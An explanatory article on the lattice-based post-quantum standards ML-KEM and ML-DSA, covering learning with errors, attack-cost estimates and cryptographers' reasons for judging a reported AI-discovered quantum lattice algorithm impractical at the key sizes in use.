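# Why cryptographers judged Claude's lattice attack no immediate threat to ML-KEM and ML-DSA

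## What ML-KEM and ML-DSA are and how attacks on them are measured

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are standards for public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first meeting to share a secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published both in August 2024 as part of its programme for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should withstand attacks by quantum ones. Both rely for their security on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain searches appear to be very hard. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that solves some of these lattice problems faster than any earlier method once the problems are large enough. Cryptographers nonetheless judged that the standards remain secure at the sizes in use. In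 *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) told organisations already running ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for the moment.

### Key agreement, signatures and Shor's algorithm

ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line on which others may be listening. When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, for example, the two machines encrypt their traffic with a fast cipher such as AES, which needs the same secret key at both ends. Under NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), also called FIPS 203, one party, Alice, generates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Bob feeds the published key into an algorithm that gives him a random 256-bit secret and a ciphertext, and he sends Alice the ciphertext. She uses her private key to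 work out the same secret from it. An eavesdropper sees the public key and the ciphertext but should learn nothing about the secret from them. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as Ryan notes, and the protocols behind Signal and iMessage use it too.

ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), or FIPS 204, lists electronic funds transfer and software distribution among the uses for such signatures. Someone who could forge them could pass off a malicious software update as the manufacturer's.

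The older schemes for both jobs, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors and of computing discrete logarithms, which means recovering an exponent from the result of repeated multiplication. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. His factoring method uses the fact that the successive powers of a number, reduced modulo the number to be factored, eventually repeat in a cycle. A quantum computer can find the length of the cycle, and a short calculation then usually gives the factors. Longer keys help little, because the computation needed for the attack grows only slowly with the length of the key.

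In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements, and it received 82. After three rounds it chose four, including the lattice schemes Kyber, which became ML-KEM, and Dilithium, which became ML-DSA. Security was its most important criterion, and some rivals failed to meet it. NIST's 2022 *Third Round Status Report* says that new attacks had badly weakened two signature candidates, Rainbow and GeMSS. Performance came second, and the lattice schemes did well on it. At the two lower security levels, Kyber's public keys and ciphertexts should each fit in a single internet packet, and both Kyber and Dilithium run fast on ordinary processors.

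The approval notice in the Federal Register (2024) also covered a third standard, for signatures built from hash functions, and NIST (2024) encouraged system administrators to begin moving to the new standards as soon as possible. Two years earlier, NIST had written that it wanted schemes from different mathematical families so that a single breakthrough would not leave the world without a usable standard. In August 2024 it had signature standards from different families, but ML-KEM was the only new standard for key agreement.

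### Learning with errors

Both standards are based on learning with errors (LWE), a problem that the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to recover secret numbers from linear equations whose results contain small errors. A toy version with two unknowns shows why this is hard. Its arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 16 + 1 = 0.

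Suppose the secret is x = 7 and y = 3, and an attacker sees two correct equations modulo 17, 3x + 5y = 2 and 4x + 11y = 10. The attacker can solve them quickly by elimination, the method taught at school. Multiplying the first equation by 4 and the second by 3 gives 12x + 3y = 8 and 12x + 16y = 13. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 13y = 5. Because 13 × 4 = 52, which is 1 modulo 17, multiplying both sides by 4 gives y = 20, which is 3. Substituting y = 3 into the original first equation gives 3x = 4, and multiplying by 6 gives x = 7.

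If the first result is changed by +1 and the second by −1, the attacker sees 3x + 5y = 3 and 4x + 11y = 9. The same steps lead to 13y = 15, so y = 9, and then to x = 3. Both are wrong, and neither is close, because the multiplications enlarged the errors. Multiplying the equations by 4 and 3 turned the errors of +1 and −1 into +4 and −3, the subtraction combined these into −7, and the last multiplication by 4 made −28, which is 6 modulo 17. Two numbers modulo 17 are at most 8 apart, so after one round of elimination the error is already nearly as large as it can be. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination takes hundreds of rounds, and the result reveals nothing about the secret.

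More equations let the attacker check a guess. Suppose a third equation is 5x + 2y = 8, again with an error of +1. The wrong pair (3, 9) gives 16, which is off by 8, while the true pair (7, 3) gives 7, which is off by 1. With only 17 × 17 = 289 pairs, an attacker can try them all. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns and works modulo 3329, so there are far too many combinations to try.

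The same equations can carry a message. Bob adds the first and third disturbed equations and gets 8x + 7y = 11. To send a 0, he transmits this equation as it is. To send a 1, he first adds 8, about half of 17, to the result, which makes it 2 modulo 17. Alice knows the secret, so she can work out that 8x + 7y is really 9. She reads 11 as a 0 because it is close to 9, and 2 as a 1 because it is far from 9. Without the secret, the two cases look alike. ML-KEM elaborates on this idea, and anyone who could solve LWE at the sizes ML-KEM uses could read what it protects.

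The equations can be turned into a lattice problem by treating their results as coordinates. In the toy example, the three undisturbed results, 2, 10 and 7, give a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all values of x and y, together with copies of them shifted by multiples of 17 along each axis, form a regular grid, which is the lattice. The disturbed results, 3, 9 and 8, give a point just off the grid, and finding the secret means finding the grid point nearest to it. This is easy in three dimensions, but the grid for the smallest version of ML-KEM has roughly 1,024 dimensions.

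### Structured lattices and the parameters NIST chose

A lattice is unstructured if every coefficient in the equations is an independent random number. FrodoKEM, one of the schemes that use unstructured lattices, reached the third round of NIST's process as an alternate. Such schemes have to transmit a lot of data, which accounted for most of FrodoKEM's overhead in NIST's comparison.

Structured lattices save space by making the coefficients repeat in a pattern. For example, if the first row of a four-row block is (a, b, c, d), the next three are (−d, a, b, c), (−c, −d, a, b) and (−b, −c, −d, a). Each row shifts the one above it one place to the right and moves the last entry to the front with its sign changed, so four numbers determine all sixteen. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a block is 256 wide, so 256 numbers determine 65,536. The pattern comes from multiplying polynomials in a number system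 called a ring, and the width of the block is the degree n.

A scheme can use one large block, which gives a ring or ideal lattice, or a grid of equal-sized blocks, which gives a module lattice. The number of blocks along a side of the grid is the rank k. Both standards use module lattices, which is why their names begin with "ML".

In the unstructured version of the signature scheme that NIST sketches in FIPS 204, one component of the public key is a table with 256 columns. Module structure replaces the table with a single column, which for the smallest version of ML-DSA means 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144. The key also stores a 32-byte seed in place of the large matrix of coefficients, which anyone can regenerate from the seed. With some rounding, the whole public key takes up 1,312 bytes. The structure also permits a fast method of multiplication, which is much of the reason the schemes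 run quickly.

| Parameter set | Degree n | Modulus q | Blocks | Security category | Public key (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 3329 | k = 2 | 1 | 800 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 256 | 3329 | k = 3 | 3 | 1,184 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 3329 | k = 4 | 5 | 1,568 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 256 | 8380417 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 1,312 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 256 | 8380417 | 6 × 5 | 3 | 1,952 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 256 | 8380417 | 8 × 7 | 5 | 2,592 |

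ML-KEM arranges its blocks in a square, so one number gives the dimensions. ML-DSA's grid can have more rows than columns, and the two digits in each version's name give its dimensions. n is 256 in every row of the table. NIST increased security by adding blocks, so every version can use the same fast arithmetic.

NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of its call for submissions, defines five security categories that compare each parameter set with an older scheme that cryptographers understand better. Breaking a category 1 scheme must take at least as much computing as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying keys. Categories 3 and 5 use AES with 192-bit and 256-bit keys, and categories 2 and 4 use the work of finding two inputs with the same output in the hash functions SHA-256 and SHA-384. NIST avoided a single figure for "bits of security" because it expected large uncertainty about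 whether new quantum algorithms would be discovered and how fast and expensive future quantum computers would be.

NIST published benchmarks for the work needed to find an AES-128 key. A classical computer needs about 2^143 gates, or elementary operations on bits, which is roughly a 1 followed by 43 zeros. The figure for a quantum computer depends on how long it can run without interruption. NIST put it at 2^170 divided by the largest number of gates the computer can feasibly run in sequence. If that number is 2^40, about what NIST thought a quantum computer might manage in a year, the search takes 2^130 quantum gates.

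### What the best earlier attacks do and what they cost

The strongest attacks known before November 2026 turn LWE into a search for a short vector. The attacker adds one dimension to the lattice so that the hidden errors become a lattice vector. Because the errors are small, this vector is far shorter than any other, and finding it reveals the secret.

Attackers carry out this search with lattice reduction. A set of basic arrows, or vectors, describes a lattice, and every point is a sum of whole-number multiples of them. Many different sets describe the same lattice. The attacker starts with a set of long vectors and replaces it step by step with one whose vectors are shorter and at wider angles to each other. In the most effective method, called BKZ, the attacker works through the lattice in blocks of β dimensions and looks for the shortest vector in each. (These blocks are unrelated to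 the 256-wide blocks of a module lattice.) A larger β gives shorter vectors but takes much more computation.

Inside each block the attacker sieves by collecting an enormous list of lattice vectors, subtracting pairs that lie close together to get shorter vectors, and repeating. *CRYPTREC* (Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of ML-KEM for the Japanese government's programme of the same name, gives the time as about 2^(0.292β) and the memory as at least 2^(0.2075β) vectors. Its simplest estimate for ML-KEM-512 implies a β of a little over 400, for which the memory formula gives a list of about 2^84 vectors. Nobody can build a memory that large, which matters for the estimates below.

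Quantum computers speed up sieving only slightly. The best quantum variants lower the 0.292 in the exponent to about 0.256, and Espitau and colleagues doubt that even this gain would remain after accounting for the overheads of quantum hardware. So before November 2026, no known attack on lattice cryptography was comparable to Shor's algorithm against RSA.

None of this makes real use of the repeating pattern in a module lattice. Researchers have built versions of lattice reduction that do, but for the ring in ML-KEM these save a modest factor at most, and estimators still treat the lattice as if it were unstructured. The one significant exception is for ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank 1. Quantum algorithms can find much shorter vectors in them than any fast classical method can, though still not short enough to threaten basic encryption. According to Espitau and colleagues,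 that advantage led most designers to avoid ideal lattices, and it is one reason ML-KEM has several blocks.

Espitau and colleagues estimate the computation needed to attack ML-KEM-512 in two ways. Their most conservative model counts only the main sieving work, without the smaller factors that come with it, and gives 2^115. Their refined model includes more of the actual operations and gives about 2^140, which is lower than the 2^143 benchmark for AES-128 by a factor of about eight to ten. The evaluators treat the refined figure as a lower bound because it omits some known overheads, worth perhaps a factor of 2^7, and ignores the work of storing and fetching vectors, which could be the largest part of the attack. They conclude that ML-KEM-512 belongs in category 1 when that work is included.

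In *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, a message to its public forum, NIST called the comparison between Kyber and AES "a very close call" on gate count alone, and relied on the memory that attacks require to decide in Kyber's favor. A critic on the same forum objected in *Kyber security level?* that estimates of 2^151 and 2^154 left very little room above 2^143, and recommended that NIST withdraw its claims that the three sizes of Kyber match AES. In 2022, MATZOV, a unit of the Israeli army, reported an improved attack that would have pushed Kyber below its security categories. Later work showed that a statistical assumption behind the report fails in the range where MATZOV applied it.

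The dispute is only about whether ML-KEM-512 is slightly stronger or slightly weaker than a cipher that nobody can break by brute force. According to *Update on category 1 security*, another post on the forum, an attack at the category 1 threshold would cost roughly six to ten orders of magnitude more than a nation state could afford. The larger parameter sets are even harder to break. The refined estimates for ML-KEM-768, which NIST recommends by default, start at 2^196.

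### Growth, asymptotic cost and concrete cost

The figures so far measure concrete complexity, the number of operations an attack needs against one particular set of parameters. Theorists more often study asymptotic complexity, how the number of operations grows as the problem gets larger. They ignore constant factors because the growth rate matters more than any constant when the problem is large enough.

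Three rates of growth in the number of operations an attack needs matter here. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of the size n, such as n^3. Exponential growth has n in the exponent, as in 2^n, which doubles each time n increases by 1. Quasi-polynomial growth lies between the two, with n raised to a multiple of log n, which increases without limit but very slowly. The table gives example values, using base-2 logarithms. The formulas are illustrations and don't describe any actual attack.

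| Growth | Formula | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^3 | 2^24 | 2^30 | 2^48 |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log n) | 2^64 | 2^100 | 2^256 |
| Quasi-polynomial, larger multiple | n^(6 log n) | 2^384 | 2^600 | 2^1536 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 2^256 | 2^1024 | 2^65536 |

The algorithms in the two quasi-polynomial rows belong to the same class, and theorists would rank both far ahead of the exponential algorithm. Both are far faster at n = 65,536, but at n = 256 the one with the larger multiple needs 2^128 times as many steps as the exponential algorithm. It becomes faster just below n = 512, and a larger multiple would raise that crossover point. Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it becomes faster only on problems too large to arise in practice.

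An asymptotic result therefore does not establish how much computation an attack needs at n = 256. The operations have to be counted at that size, and the count is rarely exact. NIST credited researchers with replacing asymptotic estimates for lattice schemes with gate counts during its third round. In the same report, it noted that several settings of the best attacks came from simulations and conjecture and had not been proved optimal, and that few people had tried to optimise attacks while accounting realistically for memory.

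### When cryptographers call a scheme broken

Cryptographers call a scheme broken well before anyone can read its messages. Their definition of security favours the attacker. For a scheme like ML-KEM, NIST assumes an attacker who can have up to 2^64 ciphertexts of their choosing decrypted, and who succeeds by learning anything at all about the key inside one other ciphertext. For signatures, the attacker may collect valid signatures on up to 2^64 messages and needs to forge only one more. If any method achieves this with less computing than the scheme's category demands, the security claim is false and cryptographers will call the parameter set broken.

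Such a method can be too slow to use in practice. An attack on ML-KEM-512 that took 2^130 gates, for example, would use thousands of times fewer gates than the benchmark, and ML-KEM-512 would no longer qualify for category 1. But a machine that performed a billion billion gates every second would still need about 40 trillion years to recover one key.

Cryptographers take such findings seriously because attacks tend to improve after publication and replacing a standard across the internet takes years. If a candidate's parameter set did not meet its claimed security category, NIST's stated remedies were to move the set to a lower category or leave it out of the standard. ML-KEM is now in use, and NIST promised to review it formally every five years, and sooner if anyone found a mathematical weakness.

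## What Anthropic proved and how it was released

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One describes the quantum attack on structured lattices. The other three are about how hard unstructured lattices are to attack, and they strengthen the case for schemes that use those lattices. *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, an article in the Chinese newsletter 每日天使 (2026), gives each paper's length and number of main theorems.

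| Paper | Pages | Main theorems |
|---|---|---|
| *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices* | 283 | 81 |
| *Approximate search SVP reduces to SIS and SIVP and, quantumly, to LWE and GapSVP* | 114 | 24 |
| *A converse of the dual attack* | 95 | 19 |
| *Public-key encryption from GapSVP within Õ(n), classically* | 49 | 8 |
| Total | 541 | 132 |

In its notes on the release, Anthropic credits the results to an internal research version of Claude. According to 每日天使, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who saw a copy before publication, said that as far as he could tell, the result came entirely from asking the model questions.

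### The theorem behind the attack

The attack applies to module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. The elements of such a ring are polynomials in x, where x^n equals −1 and n is a power of two. Multiplying repeatedly by x produces the shifting rows described earlier. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use the ring with n = 256.

The algorithm finds approximate answers to three standard problems on these lattices. The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find the grid point nearest to the origin, other than the origin itself. The shortest independent vectors problem (SIVP) is to find a set of short vectors, one for each dimension, none of which is a combination of the others. The closest vector problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given target, as in the toy example of LWE. An approximate answer may be worse than the best one by up to an agreed factor.

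The algorithm also solves some versions of LWE itself. Ring-LWE has a single block of coefficients, and Module-LWE, which ML-KEM uses, has several. According to 每日天使, the theorem covers randomly generated Module-LWE problems if the secret and the errors are small and the modulus meets certain conditions. Random problems matter in cryptography because keys are random. Because of the conditions, the algorithm may not work on a scheme even if it uses the right kind of ring. Ryan points out that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all have a large effect on whether an attack succeeds. He says the results could affect the security analysis of some schemes, including FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme that NIST selected.

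The paper's title also names integral lattices, in which the dot product of any two vectors is a whole number. Public discussion has focused on module lattices because the standards use them.

On a quantum computer, the attack takes time n^(poly(k) log n) for a module lattice of rank k and degree n, according to a footnote in the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the panel of cryptographers that assessed the results. Here poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k, and the formula leaves out factors that grow only polynomially with the length of the input.

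If k, the number of blocks, stays fixed while n grows, poly(k) is a constant and the exponent is a multiple of log n, so the time is quasi-polynomial. But the exponent also grows with k. If poly(k) were k^2, as a hypothetical example, going from two blocks to four would multiply the exponent by four. The theorem therefore guarantees a large gain as blocks get wider, but much less as their number increases. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by adding blocks.

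Even so, the result is a theoretical advance. Earlier quantum algorithms that exploited such structure worked on ideal lattices, which have a single block, whereas Anthropic's theorem holds for several blocks. CIRG also distinguishes the theorem from some recent non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. Those attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve, and their running time grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially.

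### The limits Anthropic gave

Anthropic said in its announcement that the algorithm is useful only for keys much longer than anyone uses, and that at real key sizes it is far slower than existing methods. The paper's title includes the word "galactic", which was not in the draft title that came out during the November rumours. Ryan notes that the paper describes its attacks as impractical for the parameter sets of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG agrees, and estimates that attacking the smallest parameter set would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

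Anthropic also looked for a way to make the attack practical. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the company concluded from its tests that the attack would remain theoretical. A failed attempt to extend an attack is much weaker evidence than a proof that nobody can, and CIRG expects other researchers to improve the algorithm. Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

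### Three papers in support of unstructured lattices

Cryptographers cannot prove outright that a lattice problem is hard, so they rely on reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a method for turning any fast solution of B into a fast solution of A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. The best-known example is in Regev's 2005 paper on LWE. He showed that anyone who could quickly solve randomly generated LWE problems could also, with a quantum computer, quickly solve certain problems on every lattice, including the most difficult ones. Without such a result, LWE might be hard only in rare cases, and randomly generated keys might be easy to break.

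Regev's reduction started from SIVP and from GapSVP, a yes-or-no version of the shortest vector problem (SVP). In GapSVP, the task is to decide whether a lattice's shortest vector is below a certain length or longer than that by at least a given factor, without having to find the vector. *Approximate search SVP reduces to SIS and SIVP and, quantumly, to LWE and GapSVP* shows that anyone who can solve SIVP can also do the harder-looking task of finding a short vector. So can anyone who can solve the short integer solution problem (SIS), which is to combine random vectors, using small whole-number multiples, so that they cancel out modulo q. With a quantum computer, a fast method for LWE or GapSVP is also enough, so breaking LWE in general would also solve the search version of SVP. This gives cryptographers another reason to think LWE is hard.

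*A converse of the dual attack* starts from the dual attack, a familiar way of attacking LWE and the type that MATZOV reported on in 2022. The attacker finds short vectors in a companion lattice and uses them to tell LWE equations from random ones, so finding short vectors is enough to solve LWE. A converse shows that solving LWE is enough to find short vectors. The paper also establishes that SIVP and LWE are equivalent for quantum computers when the errors are small compared with the modulus. In that range, a fast quantum method for either problem gives a fast quantum method for the other.

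The shortest paper, *Public-key encryption from GapSVP within Õ(n), classically*, describes an encryption scheme that is secure as long as GapSVP is hard with a gap of about n, where n is now the dimension of the lattice and the tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. "Short" and "long" are easier to tell apart when the gap is large, so assuming that GapSVP is hard is safer when the gap is small. "Classically" means that the construction does not need quantum computation, which Regev's 2005 argument required.

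CIRG wrote that these findings strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, but it did not extend that support to ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, named the two standards and then wrote that the other three papers support the security of "such lattice-based encryption systems". The schemes that benefit are unstructured ones such as FrodoKEM. Even for these, reductions of this kind mainly describe how difficulty grows and do not by themselves show which key sizes are safe.

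### The attacks Anthropic did not find

Anthropic reported two negative results alongside its theorems. It found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considered the second result, together with the supporting papers, meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured schemes can withstand quantum computers.

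Martin attributed the negative results to CIRG, as did Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*. But CIRG's statement reads "Anthropic said it found no improvement", so the results are Anthropic's account of its own search. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked and how capable its model was. CIRG evidently wanted to know more about such searches, because it urged AI companies in general to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

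The four papers do not affect RSA or elliptic curves, which do not use lattices. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in other cryptography now in use, and US officials referred to these in early December. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports a joint statement of 5 December in which the two companies said those discoveries are separate from the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

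### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Anthropic released the papers with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof breaks the argument into steps small enough for a computer to check, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Lean therefore catches gaps that a plausible sentence might hide from a human referee working through 541 pages.

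AI models wrote these proofs too. Anthropic has used Claude for very large projects in Lean. Its *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes one that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. Commenting on that proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that such AI-written work is now robust enough for others to build on.

Faisal counts 132 main theorems in the lattice release, which matches the total for the individual papers. The release also includes 190 intermediate statements. Anyone with the files can repeat the check in a little over an hour on a machine with 12 cores and 12 gigabytes of memory.

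The theorems are therefore proved as stated in Lean, but Lean cannot determine whether those statements match the English text of the papers. A formal theorem might, for example, include a condition on the modulus that the text leaves out, and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it. Anthropic leaves this comparison to readers and, according to Martin, says that only AI models have made it so far. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo also cautioned that formal correctness does not establish that the Lean theorems are equivalent to every published claim. He linked to a list of departures that Anthropic keeps with the proofs.

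DeMillo also wrote that a faster growth rate does not imply a practical ability to break codes, a caution more relevant to the standards than his other one. The Lean proofs confirm the growth rate but do not establish the computing resources the attack needs at n = 256.

### Two weeks from draft to publication

Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. It had taken similar precautions earlier in the year with an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says that Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June and gave advance copies of its research to government and industry partners. Anthropic announced the attack to NIST's public mailing list when it published the results.

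CIRG says the lattice drafts went to "several of us", so some of its members may have seen them later than others. The Information reported that CIRG discussed the results at an invitation-only meeting at MIT in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026). Rumours of a broken cipher were already spreading online. Anthropic published the papers and the Lean proofs on the evening of Monday 30 November, and CIRG issued its assessment the same day.

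CIRG had announced itself only days before. Otto describes it as 21 cryptographers from universities and industry who came together to "review and help navigate cryptanalytic advances". The members include Dan Boneh, Matthew Green and Chris Peikert, a lattice specialist at the University of Michigan. They do not represent their employers, which include Stanford, MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and IBM Research. The group had at most two weeks with the drafts before it published its statement, which it called an initial assessment.

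## The case that the standards are safe: the attack's cost at the sizes in use

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use the kind of lattice that Anthropic's theorem covers, so the case for their safety depends on how much computation the attack needs. CIRG argues that at the sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Anthropic and the security firm Trail of Bits agree. The argument has two parts, an estimate of the computation needed to attack the smallest versions of the standards and an explanation of why an algorithm with such a good growth rate does so badly on them.

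### The estimate of more than 2^1000 operations

In a footnote to its statement, CIRG writes that even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be "far below" the number the attack would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Plain-text copies of the statement lose the superscript and print the number as 21000, which would be a trivial amount of work. 2^1000 is about 10^301 and has 302 digits, as Otto reported. Martin compared it with the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually put at about 10^80.

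CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. Optimising matters because theorists usually write an algorithm in whatever form makes the proof simplest. They have little reason to cut the number of operations by a factor of a million if the growth rate stays the same. Counting the operations in such a version could greatly overstate the computation an attack needs.

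Assumptions that favour the attacker guard against the same mistake. If an estimator picks a low value for each step whose cost is uncertain, the total may be too low but is unlikely to be too high, so it serves as a lower bound. CIRG offered 2^1000 only "to give a sense of scale". Quoting that figure as the cost of the attack understates the true cost, which might be 2^1500 or 2^10,000.

CIRG has not shown how it reached its estimate. Its statement does not name the AI models, list the assumptions or give a separate count for each standard, so outsiders can't check the estimate line by line as they can the Lean proofs. There are also fewer independent estimates than reassuring articles, because Trail of Bits (2026) and the press took their figure from CIRG.

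PQShield, which sells post-quantum cryptography, says it did its own evaluation. In *Did Anthropic break PQC?*, published by Design & Reuse, it says the attack would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations on parameter sets like those of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Because PQShield has a commercial interest in the standards and quotes the same threshold as CIRG, its evaluation supports that lower bound but gives little indication of how far above it the real number lies.

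The estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If CIRG had overlooked a speedup of 2^100 (about 10^30), the attack would still require more than 2^900 operations. An error in a number inside the exponent would be more serious, because in a quasi-polynomial formula such a number can affect the result more than everything else combined.

### How an algorithm with better growth can lose

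Two invented running times show the effect. Neither is an estimate for Anthropic's attack or any other real attack. The first, 2^(0.3n) operations, grows exponentially. The second is 2^(10(log n)^2) operations, with the logarithm to base 2. This equals n^(10 log n), so it grows quasi-polynomially.

| n | Invented exponential curve, 2^(0.3n) | Invented quasi-polynomial curve, 2^(10(log n)^2) |
|---|---|---|
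| 256 | 2^77 | 2^640 |
| 4,096 | 2^1229 | 2^1440 |
| 8,192 | 2^2458 | 2^1690 |

At n = 256 the logarithm is 8, so the second exponent is 10 × 64 = 640, while the first is 77. The second algorithm is therefore slower by a factor of 2^563, despite its better growth rate. But doubling n doubles the first exponent and adds only 1 to the logarithm in the second. Between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the first exponent rises by 1,229 and the second by 250. The two are equal a little above n = 5,000, and beyond that the second algorithm is faster by a growing factor.

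The crossing point depends on the constant 10. If it were 1, the second algorithm would take 2^64 operations at n = 256, fewer than the first, and the curves would cross near n = 190. If it were 100, the second algorithm would take 2^6400 operations at n = 256, and the curves would cross at about n = 90,000. Theorists would describe all three versions as n^(O(log n)), where the O stands for an unspecified constant multiple.

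CIRG gives the running time of Anthropic's attack as n^(poly(k) log n), which does not specify the number that multiplies log n in the exponent. Someone who put n = 256 into the formula would have to guess that number, and depending on the guess could conclude that ML-KEM was broken or that it was in no danger. The safety argument therefore needs a count of operations like CIRG's, because the formula alone does not show how long the attack would take.

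Before Anthropic released the paper, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these constants were apparently bad enough to make the attack impractical even for someone with a quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm. He added that researchers very often improve constants.

### Wider blocks and more blocks

CIRG said that if designers scaled the standards up "in a certain way", their security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. This means widening the blocks, which raises the degree n. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep n at 256 and add blocks, which raises the rank k. The attack's exponent also includes k.

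A designer could double the number of unknowns in ML-KEM-512 from 512 to 1,024 either by keeping k = 2 and widening the blocks to 512, or by keeping the width at 256 and raising k to 4, as NIST did in ML-KEM-1024. The attacks known before November make little use of the repeating pattern inside the blocks, so the exponent in the amount of computation they need roughly doubles either way.

The choice can matter a great deal against an attack that exploits the pattern. Suppose again that poly(k) is k^2, so the exponent is proportional to k^2 × (log n)^2. Raising k from 2 to 4 quadruples the exponent, but widening the blocks from 256 to 512 raises (log n)^2 only from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by about 27%. Against this imaginary attack, the designer who widened the blocks would get much less extra security than expected, while the one who added blocks would get more than expected. The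 polynomial in Anthropic's theorem need not be k^2, but any polynomial that grows at least as fast as k would give a similar result.

When the paper came out, Aaronson called the dependence on rank its most important new information. In an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he explained that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part of the result.

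The standards' ranks are still low, and ML-KEM's is at most 4. The draft title of Anthropic's paper referred to module lattices "of Small Rank", and Ryan places ML-KEM and ML-DSA in that group. Adding blocks makes the attack harder, but the standards' lattices still belong to the family that the theorem is about.

A fixed n does not protect a scheme by itself, either. In the example with the two curves, changing the 10 to a 1 made the quasi-polynomial algorithm the faster one at n = 256. The argument about n and k makes CIRG's enormous number easier to believe and suggests that the larger parameter sets are even harder to break with this attack, but it can't replace the count. Ryan says the attack needs blocks of "extremely large degree", and PQShield says n would have to become astronomically large. CIRG's statement does not give the value of n at which the new attack would overtake the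 old ones.

### The modulus and the size of the errors

Asked whether the result breaks the standards, Ryan answers "Not yet." His reasons include the degree, the rank, the modulus and the size of the errors.

The difficulty of learning with errors depends partly on how large the errors are compared with the modulus. With no errors, the elimination method taught in school would recover the secret at once. With errors as large as the modulus allows, nobody could learn anything from the equations, including the intended recipient. Practical schemes use errors between these extremes. The ratio of error size to modulus affects how much shorter the hidden vector is than the other vectors in the lattice. If it is far shorter, even an algorithm that finds only approximately shortest vectors can pick it out, but if the difference is small, the same algorithm may return a vector that is no use to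 the attacker.

An estimate for one standard doesn't carry over to the other, even though both have n = 256. In an ML-KEM-512 key, each error is at most 3 in either direction and the modulus is 3329. In an ML-DSA key, the errors are at most 4, but the modulus is 8380417, about 2,500 times larger. ML-DSA's errors are much smaller relative to the modulus, which makes its equations easier to attack. It compensates with more blocks, using a 4 × 4 grid in its smallest version, compared with 2 × 2 in ML-KEM's. CIRG's floor covers the smallest version of each standard.

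### FN-DSA

Ryan's analysis also covers FN-DSA, NIST's planned standard for the Falcon signature scheme. NIST had not yet published an initial draft of the standard when Trail of Bits wrote about it on 1 December.

FN-DSA relies on the NTRU problem instead of learning with errors. The key's owner chooses two polynomials with small coefficients and publishes one divided by the other, using the same kind of ring arithmetic as the other standards. An attacker who recovers the small polynomials can forge signatures. The two polynomials form a short vector in a module lattice, so FN-DSA is exposed to the same general kind of attack. According to PQShield, Anthropic's algorithms can in theory recover the key of an NTRU lattice.

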